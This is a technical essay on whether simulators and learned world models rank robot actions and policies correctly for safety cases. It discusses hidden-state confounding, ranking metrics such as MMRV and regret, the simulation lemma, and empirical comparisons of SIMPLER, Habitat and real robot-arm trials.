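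### Simulators that leave out the hidden state

Even without confounding, a simulator that leaves out a hidden state can rank actions wrongly. In *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) consider the common case where the real world has a hidden variable but the simulator is a fully observed process, so its next state depends only on the current recorded state and the action. They study vending machine stocking, where the hidden variable is demand, but the mathematics applies equally to a warehouse floor.

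Their simulator is a table with one entry for each recorded state $x$ and action $a$. For a hidden variable $u$ with a limited number of values, the entry is

$$\theta^{\text{sim}}(x,a) = \sum_u \theta(x,a,u)\, \nu^{\text{sim}}(u \mid x),$$

where $\theta(x,a,u)$ is the true average outcome and $\nu^{\text{sim}}(u \mid x)$ is how often each value of $u$ occurred when the engineers calibrated the simulator. Each entry is thus an average over the hidden conditions of the past.

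Suppose that the robot's own software chose the speeds in the log without any information about water, so the simulator gives the correct slip rate, 1.2 percent, for driving slowly along the aisle. The robot could also take a detour over a ramp that is always dry, where it slips on 2 percent of trips. At first, the simulator correctly ranks the aisle as safer. Then a new leak makes the aisle wet half the time, which raises the slip rate there to 2.25 percent. The detour is now safer, but the simulator still ranks the aisle as safer because its table has not changed.

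The ranking can also go wrong from one trip to the next. If the robot slips while driving slowly along the aisle, the chance that the floor is wet rises from 20 percent to two thirds. The next slow trip past the same spot then carries a risk of about 2.8 percent, so the robot should take the ramp. A fully observed simulator still predicts 1.2 percent, because a past slip is not part of the current state. A simulator that takes earlier observations into account could learn to make this correction. (When the effect of an action takes hours or weeks to appear, it would need a much longer memory.)

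Engineers can recalibrate a simulator with new data, but those data come from the actions the robot now takes. If the robot always uses the aisle, its data won't show that someone has resurfaced the ramp or that the ramp has begun to crumble. Parikh and colleagues call this *lock-in*. When each entry in the table depends only on its own data, the entry for an untried action keeps its old value indefinitely. In one of their constructed cases, an untried action keeps improving and overtakes the usual one, and the loss from never switching grows with the square of the time. Lock-in matters to a safety case because a new policy often takes actions that the old one avoided, so the simulator compares outdated figures for the new policy with current figures for the old one.

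They also prove a limit on detecting such changes. If a change affects only the outcomes of actions that nobody takes, the records look exactly as they would without it. A test for the change can then do better than guessing only to the extent that someone is likely to try one of those actions. When the untried action is worse, trying it leads to a worse outcome, which in a warehouse might be an injury.

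Knowing how the hidden state works can partly replace such trials. Engineers who already know the four slip rates in the table can work out from a slip rate of 2.25 percent on slow trips that the floor is now wet half the time. They can then calculate, without driving fast, that fast trips would slip 10.5 percent of the time. Parikh and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It is a good argument for physics-based simulators, which apply the same equations to untried actions, but only if the simulator includes the water. An engineer who estimated the floor's friction from the fast trips in the operators' log would get the dry value.

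### What would have happened in one accident

Now suppose that a simulator's interventional predictions are all correct. It predicts that driving fast causes slips on 4.8 percent of trips and driving slowly on 1.2 percent, so it ranks the speeds correctly. A robot that was driving fast then slips and injures someone. Investigators cannot fully determine from the two rates whether driving slowly would have prevented the accident.

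Yang and colleagues prove this with two models in which an outcome depends on a random disturbance $U$, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the first model, actions $a$ and $a'$ both give the outcome $U$. In the second, $a$ gives $U$ and $a'$ gives $-U$. Because the normal distribution is symmetric about its mean of 0, $U$ and $-U$ have the same distribution, so each action has the same distribution of outcomes in both models. No experiment that tries one action per occasion can tell the models apart. Yet on a given occasion, switching from $a$ to $a'$ changes nothing in the first model and changes the outcome by $-2U$ in the second.

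Suppose the outcome is how far a robot drifts to the right, in metres, and a worker stands 1 metre away on that side. In both models, either action hits the worker about 16 percent of the time. In the first model, the two actions hit the worker on the same occasions, so switching from $a$ to $a'$ never harms someone who would otherwise have been safe. In the second, $a'$ hits the worker only when the robot would have drifted more than a metre to the left under $a$, so the switch harms someone who would otherwise have been safe about 16 percent of the time.

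Sometimes the rates narrow the answer considerably. In the wet-floor example, at most 1.2 of every 4.8 slips at high speed could also have happened at low speed, so slower driving would have prevented 75 to 100 percent of them. That may be enough to decide on a speed limit, but not to determine what would have happened in a particular accident.

Most claims in a safety case don't need counterfactuals. Interventional predictions are enough to choose the safer of two software versions or to show that an injury rate is below a limit. The case needs counterfactuals if it relies on an accident investigation that blames the robot's decision rather than bad luck, or if it claims that an update will not injure anyone whom the old version would not have injured.

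It is tempting to get a counterfactual by rerunning the simulator with the same random numbers and a different action. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that training on recordings doesn't justify this for a learned simulator. A simulator can match the recordings perfectly while the same random number stands for a gust from the left under one action and a gust from the right under another. The paper offers a practical alternative for short movements. It takes the outcome that really occurred and adds the simulator's predicted difference between the two actions:

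$$\text{estimate for } a' = \text{observed outcome} + \text{prediction for } a' - \text{prediction for } a.$$

On four simulated systems, the model explained 38 to 46 percent of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes without this method and 86 to 96 percent with it. The method assumes that the disturbance acts as a separate force, like a current pushing a boat. According to the paper, it can fail in cases such as sudden contacts and disturbances that scale the effect of a command.

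Water on the floor scales the effect of a command, and in the earlier braking example it cut braking to a quarter. Suppose the robot braked gently on the wet floor. It was commanded to slow by 1 metre per second each second, but slowed by only 0.25. If the floor is wet 20 percent of the time, a good simulator predicts average decelerations of 0.85 for gentle braking and 1.7 for full braking. The formula then gives $0.25 + 1.7 - 0.85 = 1.1$ for full braking, but the true figure is 0.5. From 2 metres per second, the robot would seem to stop in 1.8 metres, just short of a worker 2 metres ahead, but it would actually need 4 metres. An investigator using this method would wrongly conclude that harder braking would have prevented the accident.

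### When recordings are enough

A good reply to the argument about confounding is that observational and interventional predictions coincide under three conditions, which many robots can meet. The recorded outcome must be the one the recorded action produces. The history available to the simulator must contain everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. Every action the engineer wants to compare must have had some chance of occurring in every situation that matters. Yu and Yang and colleagues give essentially the same conditions.

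A robot that chooses its own actions can meet the condition about history more easily than a human operator, because its software can act only on what its sensors report, and engineers can record all of that. Yu and colleagues accept that observational and interventional predictions coincide for fully instrumented simulators and for many tabletop robots. An operator who drives through the robot's cameras comes closer to meeting the condition than one who walks beside it, though a colleague may still have told her about the leak. The simulator must also take the recorded information as input. If a logged moisture reading influenced the robot's speed but the simulator receives only camera images, the confounding returns.

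Recording the hidden cause may not be enough either. Suppose the warehouse installs a moisture sensor and the operators drive as before, fast only on dry floors and slowly only on wet ones. The confounding is gone, but the new log lacks coverage because it has no fast trips on wet floors or slow trips on dry ones. The engineers still have to try those combinations or use physical knowledge to predict the results.

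Choosing the speed at random solves both problems. If the robot picks its speed by coin toss on 5,000 trips, about 2,500 trips will be fast, with about 120 slips, and about 2,500 will be slow, with about 30 slips. These counts give the correct slip rate for each speed without anyone having to measure the water.

The chances don't have to be equal, as long as someone records them. For example, a controller with a moisture sensor might drive fast with probability 0.9 on a dry floor and 0.1 on a wet one, and log these probabilities but not the moisture. The raw slip rates are 1.5 percent for fast trips and 2.9 percent for slow ones, which is again the wrong order. But if the engineers weight each trip by one divided by the probability of the speed chosen, each of the rare fast trips on wet floors counts ten times, and the rates become 4.8 percent for fast trips and 1.2 percent for slow ones.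 Parikh and colleagues prove that this correction also works when the probabilities change in response to earlier results. It fails if the probability of an action is ever zero.

Such data are hard to collect safely when the actions are dangerous. The 2,500 random fast trips would cause about 120 slips, compared with 40 if the operators drove the same number of trips in their usual way, so a developer would want to run them in an aisle without people.

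The reply is weakest for world models that learn from videos of people. These videos contain no robot commands, so a separate program has to infer actions from hand movements. As Yu and colleagues point out, the videos also don't show what the person knew. Even repeated trials from the same starting point don't fully solve this, because the program makes errors when it infers actions. A test then measures the combined accuracy of the program and the world model, and a wrong ranking could come from either.

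## What does it mean to rank actions correctly, and how is it measured?

An engineer ranks two actions by comparing their average outcomes in the same situation, and ranks two policies by running each through many situations and comparing the totals. A simulator can therefore rank policies correctly and still rank the more dangerous action higher in a single situation where someone gets hurt.

### Single actions and whole policies

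Let $h$ be everything the robot has observed and done so far. Let $Q(h,a)$ be the average outcome if someone imposes action $a$ after $h$ and the robot then follows its usual policy, and let $\hat Q(h,a)$ be the simulator's estimate. The simulator ranks two actions correctly in situation $h$ if $\hat Q$ puts them in the same order as $Q$. A policy's value $J(\pi)$ is the average outcome of whole runs under $\pi$, so each situation counts in proportion to how often it arises. A simulator's mistake about a rare situation therefore barely changes its estimate of $J(\pi)$.

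Suppose a warehouse has a washing bay where the floor is always wet. On 10 trips in every million, a worker in the bay steps out close in front of the robot. If the robot brakes, it always hits the worker, while turning injures someone one time in ten because crates fall. A simulator that doesn't model the water predicts the results of turning correctly, but predicts that braking never hits anyone. The old software turns at the bay and injures 100 people per million trips elsewhere. The new software brakes at the bay and injures 40 people per million trips elsewhere.

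| Injuries per million trips | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Old software (turns at the bay) | 101 | 101 |
| New software (brakes at the bay) | 50 | 40 |
| New software, changed to turn at the bay | 41 | 41 |

The simulator correctly ranks the new software as safer than the old. At the bay, though, it ranks braking as safer than turning, when braking is actually ten times as dangerous. A developer who used the simulator to decide whether the new software should turn there would see 41 injuries with turning and 40 with braking, and would leave the braking in place. Braking at the bay causes a fifth of the new software's real injuries.

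Yu and colleagues recommend testing actions directly, by trying two actions from the same history and checking whether the simulator correctly predicts which does better and by how much. Their example pass marks for tabletop robots require a simulator to put 70 percent of action pairs and 75 percent of policy pairs in the right order. They call these numbers illustrative, and for a safety case they would be far too lenient, because the up to 30 percent of action pairs that a passing simulator may get wrong could include those in the washing bay.

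### Four ways to score a policy ranking

Suppose three policies succeed on 90, 85 and 40 percent of real trials, and simulator A predicts 60, 70 and 20 percent. It underestimates all three and ranks the second-best policy above the best. How serious these errors are depends on the measure used.

The *Pearson correlation* measures how close the points lie to a straight line when one plots simulated success $S_i$ against real success $R_i$:

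$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)(S_i - \bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2 \sum_i (S_i - \bar S)^2}}.$$

The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and for simulator A it is 0.96. It is this high because of the weak third policy. Without that policy, only the two swapped policies remain, and the correlation is −1.

*Spearman's rank correlation* applies the same formula to the ranks (first, second, third) instead of the success rates. For simulator A it is 0.5.

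*Regret* is the real performance a developer loses by choosing the simulator's favourite:

$$\text{regret} = \max_i R_i - R_{k}, \quad \text{where } k \text{ is the policy with the highest } S.$$

The policy that simulator A ranks first succeeds 85 percent of the time in the real world, and the best policy succeeds 90 percent of the time, so the regret is 0.05. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a paper on choosing treatment policies in healthcare, also uses a version of regret for shortlists. If a developer tests simulator A's top two policies in the real world, the regret falls to zero.

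Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) introduced the fourth measure in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, along with SIMPLER, a collection of simulated scenes for testing robot arms. They wanted policies that do better in reality to do better in the simulator too, without trying to reproduce real success rates exactly. They found the usual correlations unsatisfactory for judging this. Pearson's correlation penalises a simulator that ranks policies correctly if its success rates don't follow a straight line when plotted against the real ones, and it can change drastically with small amounts of noise when the policies perform similarly. Spearman's treats a swap of two nearly equal policies like a swap of a good one and a bad one.

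Their *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) charges each swapped pair the real difference between the two policies, takes the worst charge for each policy, and averages:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(S_i < S_j) \ne (R_i < R_j)\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 if the simulator has the pair in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Simulator A swaps only the first two policies, which differ by 0.05 in reality. The largest violations for the three policies are therefore 0.05, 0.05 and 0, and the MMRV is their mean, $0.10/3 \approx 0.033$.

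Now take a simulator B that swaps the second and third policies instead:

| | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 0.60, 0.70, 0.20 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.60 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.96 | −0.24 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Regret | 0.05 | 0 |
| MMRV | 0.033 | 0.30 |

Simulator B has zero regret because the policy it ranks first is the best one, but it ranks a policy that fails most of the time above one that succeeds 85 percent of the time. Spearman's correlation is the same for both simulators. Regret is the relevant figure for a single choice among these three policies, but a developer who plans to keep using the simulator on later versions should care more about the MMRV.

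Readers should check which formula a paper uses, because Yu and colleagues use the same name for one that counts positions in the ranking instead of differences in success. Their version gives 0.33 for both simulators, ten times the SIMPLER figure for simulator A.

None of the four measures detects a uniform bias. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which tests policies for a surgical robot in a learned world model, therefore also reports the *mean bias error*, the average of $S_i - R_i$. For simulator A it is −0.22.

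All these measures use a fixed set of policies. A policy trained inside the simulator is a harder test, because it may exploit the simulator's errors as planning programs do. Yu and colleagues define the *exploitability gap* as the simulated value of such a policy minus its real value. In their survey, about a dozen of roughly forty papers on learned world models for robots measured agreement on policy rankings, and essentially none measured this gap.

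### How much five policies can show

Suppose a developer compares five policies and finds a Pearson correlation of 0.9. A standard method by the statistician Ronald Fisher converts the correlation to

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} = 1.47,$$

which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3} = 0.71$ for $n = 5$ policies. The 95 percent interval for $z$ runs from 0.09 to 2.86. Converted back, the correlation could be anything from 0.09 to 0.99, which is to say almost nonexistent or almost perfect. With eight policies, the number in the Google DeepMind test, a correlation of 0.9 would have an interval of 0.53 to 0.98. With 20 it would be 0.76 to 0.96.

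These intervals are only a rough guide. Fisher's method assumes that the policies are a random sample from a population with normally distributed scores, but researchers choose the policies, often to include weak and strong ones. Rankings are also less informative when there are few policies. A simulator that ordered policies at random would put three in the correct order one time in six, and five in the correct order one time in 120.

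*Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much rank correlations can differ between small sets of policies. It tests an easily computed score for robot policies, the average squared difference between the policy's actions and a human demonstrator's. (This is not a simulator, but the statistics are the same.) A lower error should mean more successes, so a perfect score would have a rank correlation of −1 with success. Over 27 policies it was −0.61. Among five versions of one policy that differed in training time it was −1.00, so testing only those five would have made the score look perfect. Among five that differed in the amount of training data it was +0.90, almost exactly the wrong order.

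Success rates measured in real trials are uncertain too. An engineer needs about 680 real trials of each policy to have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference between one that succeeds 90 percent of the time and one that succeeds 85 percent. With 50 trials each, the real results may rank the policies in the wrong order, and a simulator that gives the opposite order may be right.

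Yu and colleagues suggest that tests on real robots include at least three to five policies of clearly different strength, with confidence intervals. Clear differences make the real order easier to establish, but also easier for the simulator to reproduce. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that the simulator can correctly rank last month's software against this month's, since the two may differ very little.

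### How much error a ranking tolerates

If the simulator's estimate of each policy's value is within $e$ of the truth, it must rank policy $A$ above policy $B$ whenever their true values differ by more than $2e$:

$$\hat J(A) \;\ge\; J(A) - e \;>\; J(B) + e \;\ge\; \hat J(B).$$

The same factor of two limits the regret. The policy that ranks first in the simulator has a true value at most $2e$ below that of the best policy. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows this for policies trained in an imperfect model.

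To use this rule, an engineer needs to know $e$, an error over whole runs, but errors over one step are easier to measure. The *simulation lemma*, a basic result in reinforcement learning (the training of policies by trial and error), connects the two. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next state, in any situation. If the real robot slips on 3 percent of steps and the simulator predicts 2 percent, with everything else correct, then $\delta = 0.01$.

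Start reality and the simulator in the same state, with the same policy. After one step, the two probability distributions agree on at least $1-\delta$ of their total. After the second step they still agree on at least $1-\delta$ of that part, so after $H$ steps the overlap is at least $(1-\delta)^H$. Lobel and Parr prove this step. Now suppose that the only outcome of interest is whether a single failure, such as a collision, happens during the run. The simulated and real failure probabilities can differ only through the part that no longer overlaps:

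$$|\hat J - J| \;\le\; 1 - (1-\delta)^H \;\le\; H\delta.$$

So the error is at most the one-step error times the horizon. Textbook versions of this bound often contain the square of the horizon because they add up a reward at every step. They may also have a factor of one half because they measure the one-step error as $2\delta$.

A one-step error of 0.001 would be excellent for a learned simulator. But over 1,000 steps, which is 100 seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second, $H\delta$ is 1, which is useless as a bound because any two probabilities differ by at most 1. The tighter expression gives 0.63, but to guarantee the order of two policies, their failure probabilities would have to differ by more than twice that, 1.26, which is impossible. To guarantee the order of two policies whose injury risks differ by one in a million per run, $\delta$ would have to be below 5 in 10 billion.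 If the simulator leaves out some event, an engineer would need to observe about six billion steps without it to show with 95 percent confidence that the event is that rare.

The lemma also requires the one-step error to be small in every situation, including unrecorded ones. A second version, in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), instead uses the average error over the recorded data and adds a term for how far the tested policy departs from the behaviour policy. A policy that acts very differently from the behaviour policy therefore gets a weaker guarantee, even if the simulator matches the recordings perfectly.

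The bound is sufficient for a correct ranking but not necessary. Lobel and Parr show that no tighter bound holds in general, using an example in which the simulator errs in the same direction at every step. Real errors may partly cancel within a run, and they can also cancel between policies. If two policies really cause 50 and 60 injuries per million trips and the simulator adds 20 to both, the order stays correct even though the error is twice the gap. If it adds 20 only to the safer policy, perhaps because that policy brakes more often, the order reverses.

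Whether a flaw matters can therefore depend on the comparison. Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *SIRIS* with a simulator of the computers that run language models. They introduced one flaw at a time and found 29 pairs of workloads where the flawed simulator recommended the same design for both. In each pair, the flaw changed the predictions for both workloads, but the original simulator confirmed the recommendation for only one. Knowing a robot simulator's defects is therefore not enough to tell whether its rankings are right. It is also necessary to check how each defect affects the actions or policies being compared.

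### Errors that do not affect the choice

Some simulator errors cannot change the ranking of actions. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that omits the static would fail a strict comparison of images but still predict the value of every policy perfectly.

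Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this idea exact. Suppose a function $v$ assigns a value to every state. For a policy $\pi$, one can calculate the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state,

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = E\big[\,r + \gamma\, v(s')\,\big],$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a factor below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A simulator is *value equivalent* to reality, for a given set of policies and value functions, if this calculation gives the same result in both for every policy and function in the set. It may be wrong about everything else.

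Value equivalence refers to a stated set of policies. A warehouse simulator with the wrong friction in the side aisle can be value equivalent for policies that never enter it. If the next software release sends the robot into that aisle, the simulator is no longer good enough. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or value functions never enlarges the set of acceptable simulators, and that with enough of them only a perfect simulator remains. Surprisingly few policies are needed for this. If the robot can only brake or turn, requiring value equivalence for one policy that always brakes and one that always turns is as strict as requiring it for all possible policies.

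Value equivalence is also a stricter requirement than correct ranking, since it rules out a simulator that doubles every injury rate but still ranks the actions correctly. Requiring only that the best achievable score be right would be too weak because, as Dann and colleagues point out, two worlds can share the same best score and reach it with completely different policies. They propose judging a simulator by its largest value error over all policies of interest. A developer who knew that error could be certain of the simulator's ranking of two policies once their values differed by more than twice that amount.

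Developers usually train and test simulators on something other than how well they rank actions, such as the accuracy of the next predicted image. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term *objective mismatch* for the general problem of optimising one measure in the hope that another will improve. In its experiments, models that predicted the next step better did not always lead to better control. One reason is that average accuracy can hide important errors. Dann and colleagues note that a model can be 99 percent accurate on average and still fail at one crucial step that a policy learns to visit repeatedly.

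The action errors in Huang and colleagues' study show the same effect. A robot arm spends most of its time moving through free space, where many paths are equally good, so harmless differences dominate the average error. When the researchers counted only the short stretches that decide the outcome, such as the grasp, and ignored small timing differences, the rank correlation over the 27 policies strengthened from −0.61 to −0.87.

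Simulated people can have this problem too. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) built models of human drivers from motorway recordings, and models of people handing over objects from recordings of 13 pairs. They scored each model's realism and trained robot policies against it. The realism scores did not consistently predict how well the policies performed, and the models' realism ranking changed with the way the researchers represented the movements. The study only covers training, though, and a simulated driver that is useful for training may still be unreliable for judging which policy is safer.

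### Ranking by success and ranking by harm

Published rankings of robot policies mostly use task success, but a safety case needs a ranking by harm, and the two rankings can be opposite. A faster robot may deliver 98 percent of its crates on time and injure 20 people per million trips, while a slower one delivers 95 percent and injures 5. A simulator that models only ordinary trips well could rank the two correctly by deliveries but wrongly by injuries, which depend on wet floors and people stepping into the robot's path.

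The usual measures work poorly for such small numbers. If a simulator reversed the order of two actions that cause 5 and 20 injuries per million trips, the MMRV would be only 0.000015, which looks like a perfect score of 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. It would be better to base the penalty on the ratio of the two rates, which is 4. Regret should likewise count the extra injuries caused by the action the simulator ranks highest, not the crates it fails to deliver.

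The ranking also depends on how one weighs severity. Suppose one policy causes 1 unit of damage in every tenth run, and another causes 50 units once in 1,000 runs. The second causes less damage on average (0.05 units per run against 0.1) but 50 times as much in the worst thousandth of runs. *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (2020) argues that the score for a ranking should depend on how the ranking will be used. For safety-critical applications, it suggests versions of regret based on *conditional value at risk*, the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. A developer should fix that share before seeing the results, since it can determine which policy ranks higher.

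Checking a ranking by harm against reality is the hardest part. If two versions have true rates of one and two injuries per million hours, establishing which is safer would take about 24 million hours of operation with each. Developers therefore measure more frequent events instead, such as near misses and hard braking, or the closest distance to a person. These substitutes make testing practical but can reintroduce objective mismatch. For example, a robot that creeps past a worker at a distance of 30 centimetres scores worse on distance than one that speeds past at 60 centimetres, but it may well be safer.

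## Do simulators rank robot policies as real trials do?

Researchers have found that some simulators rank small groups of robot-arm policies in nearly the same order as real trials do, usually after tuning the simulator to the robot or the policies to the simulator. The rankings often stop matching when researchers test a different kind of policy or look at each task separately. Almost all the evidence comes from robot arms moving objects on a table, and it concerns whether they complete the task, not whether they hurt anyone.

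### Robots that slid along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) ran an early test of this kind. They made a 3D scan of a laboratory, loaded it into the Habitat simulator, and tried nine navigation policies in both the real and the simulated laboratory, with the obstacles in the same positions. The robot was a LoCoBot, a small wheeled machine with a camera. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of its goal in at most 200 steps.

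Under the settings of a 2019 navigation competition, the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. The correlation was higher, at 0.603, for a score that also rewards short routes. Even with that score, 9 of the 36 pairs of policies ranked in the opposite order in simulation and in real trials, so the competition's winner might well have lost on a real robot.

The main cause was how Habitat handled collisions. When a simulated robot drove into a wall at an angle, it slid along the wall and kept going, while the real LoCoBot stopped on contact. Policies trained by trial and error in the simulator used this sliding to take shortcuts, and some of their routes were shorter than any a real robot could drive. *Out of the Box* (2021) tested policies from the same simulator on a LoCoBot in unfamiliar rooms, and the robot tended to get stuck when it tried to slide.

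An error like this can reverse a ranking because policies exploit it to different degrees. A careful policy that stays clear of walls gains nothing from it, while one that scrapes round every corner moves up the simulated ranking despite being the most likely to fail in a real building. Checking how closely the simulator resembles the real world would probably miss the error. An engineer could compare Habitat's images with the laboratory, or replay recorded drives that never touched a wall, and find nothing wrong.

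Kadian and colleagues then searched for simulator settings that made the simulated and real results agree better. A few simple changes raised the correlation for success from 0.18 to 0.844 and for the route score from 0.603 to 0.875. The number of reversed pairs fell from 9 to 5. Because they chose the settings for their high correlation, 0.844 is probably somewhat optimistic for policies outside the study. The correlations are also uncertain because the study had only nine policies. By Fisher's method, the 95 percent interval for the success correlation runs from −0.55 to 0.75 before the changes and from 0.41 to 0.97 after them. There is less doubt about the sliding, because the researchers could watch it happen.

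### Copying a real workbench

SIMPLER, the collection of simulated scenes for which Li and colleagues devised the MMRV, applied the same idea to robot arms. *Sim-as-eval* (2026), a robotics project's online notes on this research, describes two corrections. Li and colleagues adjusted the stiffness and damping of each simulated joint until the arm reproduced movements recorded from the real one. They also pasted the simulated arm and objects onto photographs of the real workbench, so that the images given to the policy had a real background.

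*Sim-as-eval* compared six policies of very different strength, with 24 to 75 real trials per task. On tasks for a Google robot arm, the correlation averaged 0.924, with an MMRV of 0.056. Averaging results over many varied simulated scenes, without the photographs, gave 0.778 and 0.143 instead. On a second arm, the inexpensive WidowX, the simulator ranked all the policies correctly on every task but one.

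This was an easier test than the one in Habitat. Three of the six policies were the same network at different stages of training, so their real order was fairly predictable. All six had also learned from recordings of real robots, so their training could not have taught them to exploit the simulator's errors. A developer who trains a policy in the same simulator later used for safety evidence is in a situation closer to the Habitat test, where Kadian and colleagues first found a correlation of 0.18.

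### A policy that scored 12 percent in simulation and 94 percent in reality

SIMPLER did much worse in a later test by other researchers. *Sim-as-eval* reports that one policy, Open π0, failed in all 50 simulated attempts to put a toy aubergine in a sink but succeeded in 47 of 50 real ones. This suggests that a simulator validated on some families of policies can give badly wrong results for a new one.

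The figures come from *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that tests robot arms around the clock with very little human help. The ejected-can study is by a different Zhou and colleagues. In the April 2025 version of *AutoEval*, the simulated score is 6 successes in 50, not 0, which still leaves a gap of 82 percentage points. But the five other policies failed every real attempt at this task, and none succeeded more than 3 times in simulation. SIMPLER therefore picked the right policy but badly underestimated its success rate, so this famous failure is one of calibration.

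The ranking failures are in the other tasks. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues ran six policies on a WidowX arm and in SIMPLER, 50 times each on every task, and a person judged the real trials. The table lists the policies by network name, and its correlations and regrets are calculated from the published counts.

| Task | Simulator's favourite (simulated, real successes) | Best real policy (real successes) | Pearson correlation | Regret |
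|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put aubergine in sink | Open π0 (6, 47) | Open π0 (47) | 0.85 | 0 |
| Open drawer | Open π0 (34, 24) | OpenVLA (40) | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| Put aubergine in basket | Open π0 (45, 7) | MiniVLA (38) | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Close drawer | SuSIE (41, 13) | MiniVLA (49) | 0.27 | 0.72 |

The basket task is the sink task in reverse, with the same arm and the same aubergine. Open π0 succeeded in 90 percent of trials in SIMPLER but only 14 percent in reality. For a safety case, overestimating a policy is more dangerous than underestimating it. SIMPLER also ranked Open π0 above a policy that succeeded in 76 percent of real trials.

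The drawer-opening task shows that a simulator can correlate highly with reality and still pick the wrong policy. Three policies were weak and three were strong in both simulation and reality, which was enough to produce a correlation of 0.94. But the simulator ranked the worst of the three strong policies first. A developer who chose that policy would have got 24 successes in 50 trials instead of 40.

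Nearly all of this disagreement disappears when the results of the four tasks are added together. SIMPLER ranks Open π0 first and MiniVLA second, as the real trials do, and the correlation is 0.82. The simulator's large errors for Open π0 on the sink and basket tasks almost cancel, so the policy has 109 successes in 200 simulated runs and 123 in 200 real ones. The pooled ranking only swaps OpenVLA and SuSIE, even though the simulator ranked the wrong policy first on three of the four tasks. A safety case that quotes only a pooled ranking could hide errors of this size.

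Zhou, Atreya and colleagues suggest that the remaining differences in appearance and physics affect some policies more than others, but they did not isolate the cause. It is also unclear how much it mattered that five of the six policies were not in SIMPLER's original comparison, because the only one that was, Octo, failed almost everywhere in both simulation and reality.

### Scores on recorded data

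It takes less work to skip the simulator and score a policy by its average squared error against recorded actions, the score that Huang and colleagues examined. For robot arms, this score ranks policies even less accurately than simulators do. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues calculated it for five policies on 400 recorded movements. Open π0 had by far the largest error, 0.085, compared with 0.015 for OpenVLA, but it succeeded more often in real trials than any of the other four. The policy with the smallest error, 0.009, appears to be the one that failed all 250 of its real trials.

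A policy that does a task differently from the recording but equally well gets a bad score, and the same could happen to self-driving software scored on recorded drives. Braking half a second earlier than the recorded driver increases the error but may be safer. The robot-arm trials can't show how often this happens on roads. To find out, a self-driving developer would need to run paired closed-loop tests of several software versions.

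### Three simulators, one robot

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators on the same five policies. (VLA stands for vision-language-action, a kind of policy that receives images and a written instruction.) The researchers tested the policies on nine table-top tasks, such as moving an object into a box or opening something hinged, with 1,115 trials on a real arm and 11,800 in simulation.

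They also changed the conditions in four ways. They altered the lighting or blurred the image, moved the objects, reworded the instruction, or replaced the object with one the policy hadn't seen. For each change, they calculated the rank correlation between simulated and real results:

| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
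| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | not tested | 0.40 |

VLA-Arena ranked the five policies perfectly when the instruction changed but no better than chance when the lighting changed. A validation report that gave only the first result would be accurate but very misleading. The averages also don't show how little the simulators helped with the most practical decision, which policy to use. REALM and VLA-Arena both ranked π0.5 first under all four changes. In real trials, π0.5 did best under three of them, but a newer version of NVIDIA's GR00T did best when the appearance changed. Assuming that π0.5 was always best, without running any simulations, would have led to the same choices.

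The ranking from real trials is uncertain here too, because each policy had only five trials per task under each change, or about 45 over nine tasks. If two policies both have a true success rate of 50 percent, their measured rates over 45 trials will differ by 10 points or more about a third of the time. Some of the agreement could also be luck, since a random order of five policies has a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12 percent of the time.

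The study's main advice to simulator designers is that policies should fail in simulation for the same reasons as in reality. On the real arm, unfamiliar objects reduced performance most, followed by changes in layout, wording and appearance. REALM reproduced this order, but in VLA-Arena, changes in layout reduced performance much more than new objects did. The researchers report that simulators with more realistic patterns of failure also ranked policies better. This is plausible, but they compared only three simulators.

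They also argue that a simulator's general realism matters more than an exact match between simulated and real objects. When they replaced a banana in REALM with a carrot, a cucumber and three other foods, the success rates changed but the policies' ranking stayed the same. All five substitutes are long and fairly easy to grip, so an object that is harder to grip, such as a wine glass or a wet bar of soap, would have tested the claim better.

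### Adapting the policy to the simulator

A policy trained on real camera images may fail in a simulator only because simulated images look slightly different from real ones. Two recent studies reduce this problem by training the policy a little more on simulated examples before testing it.

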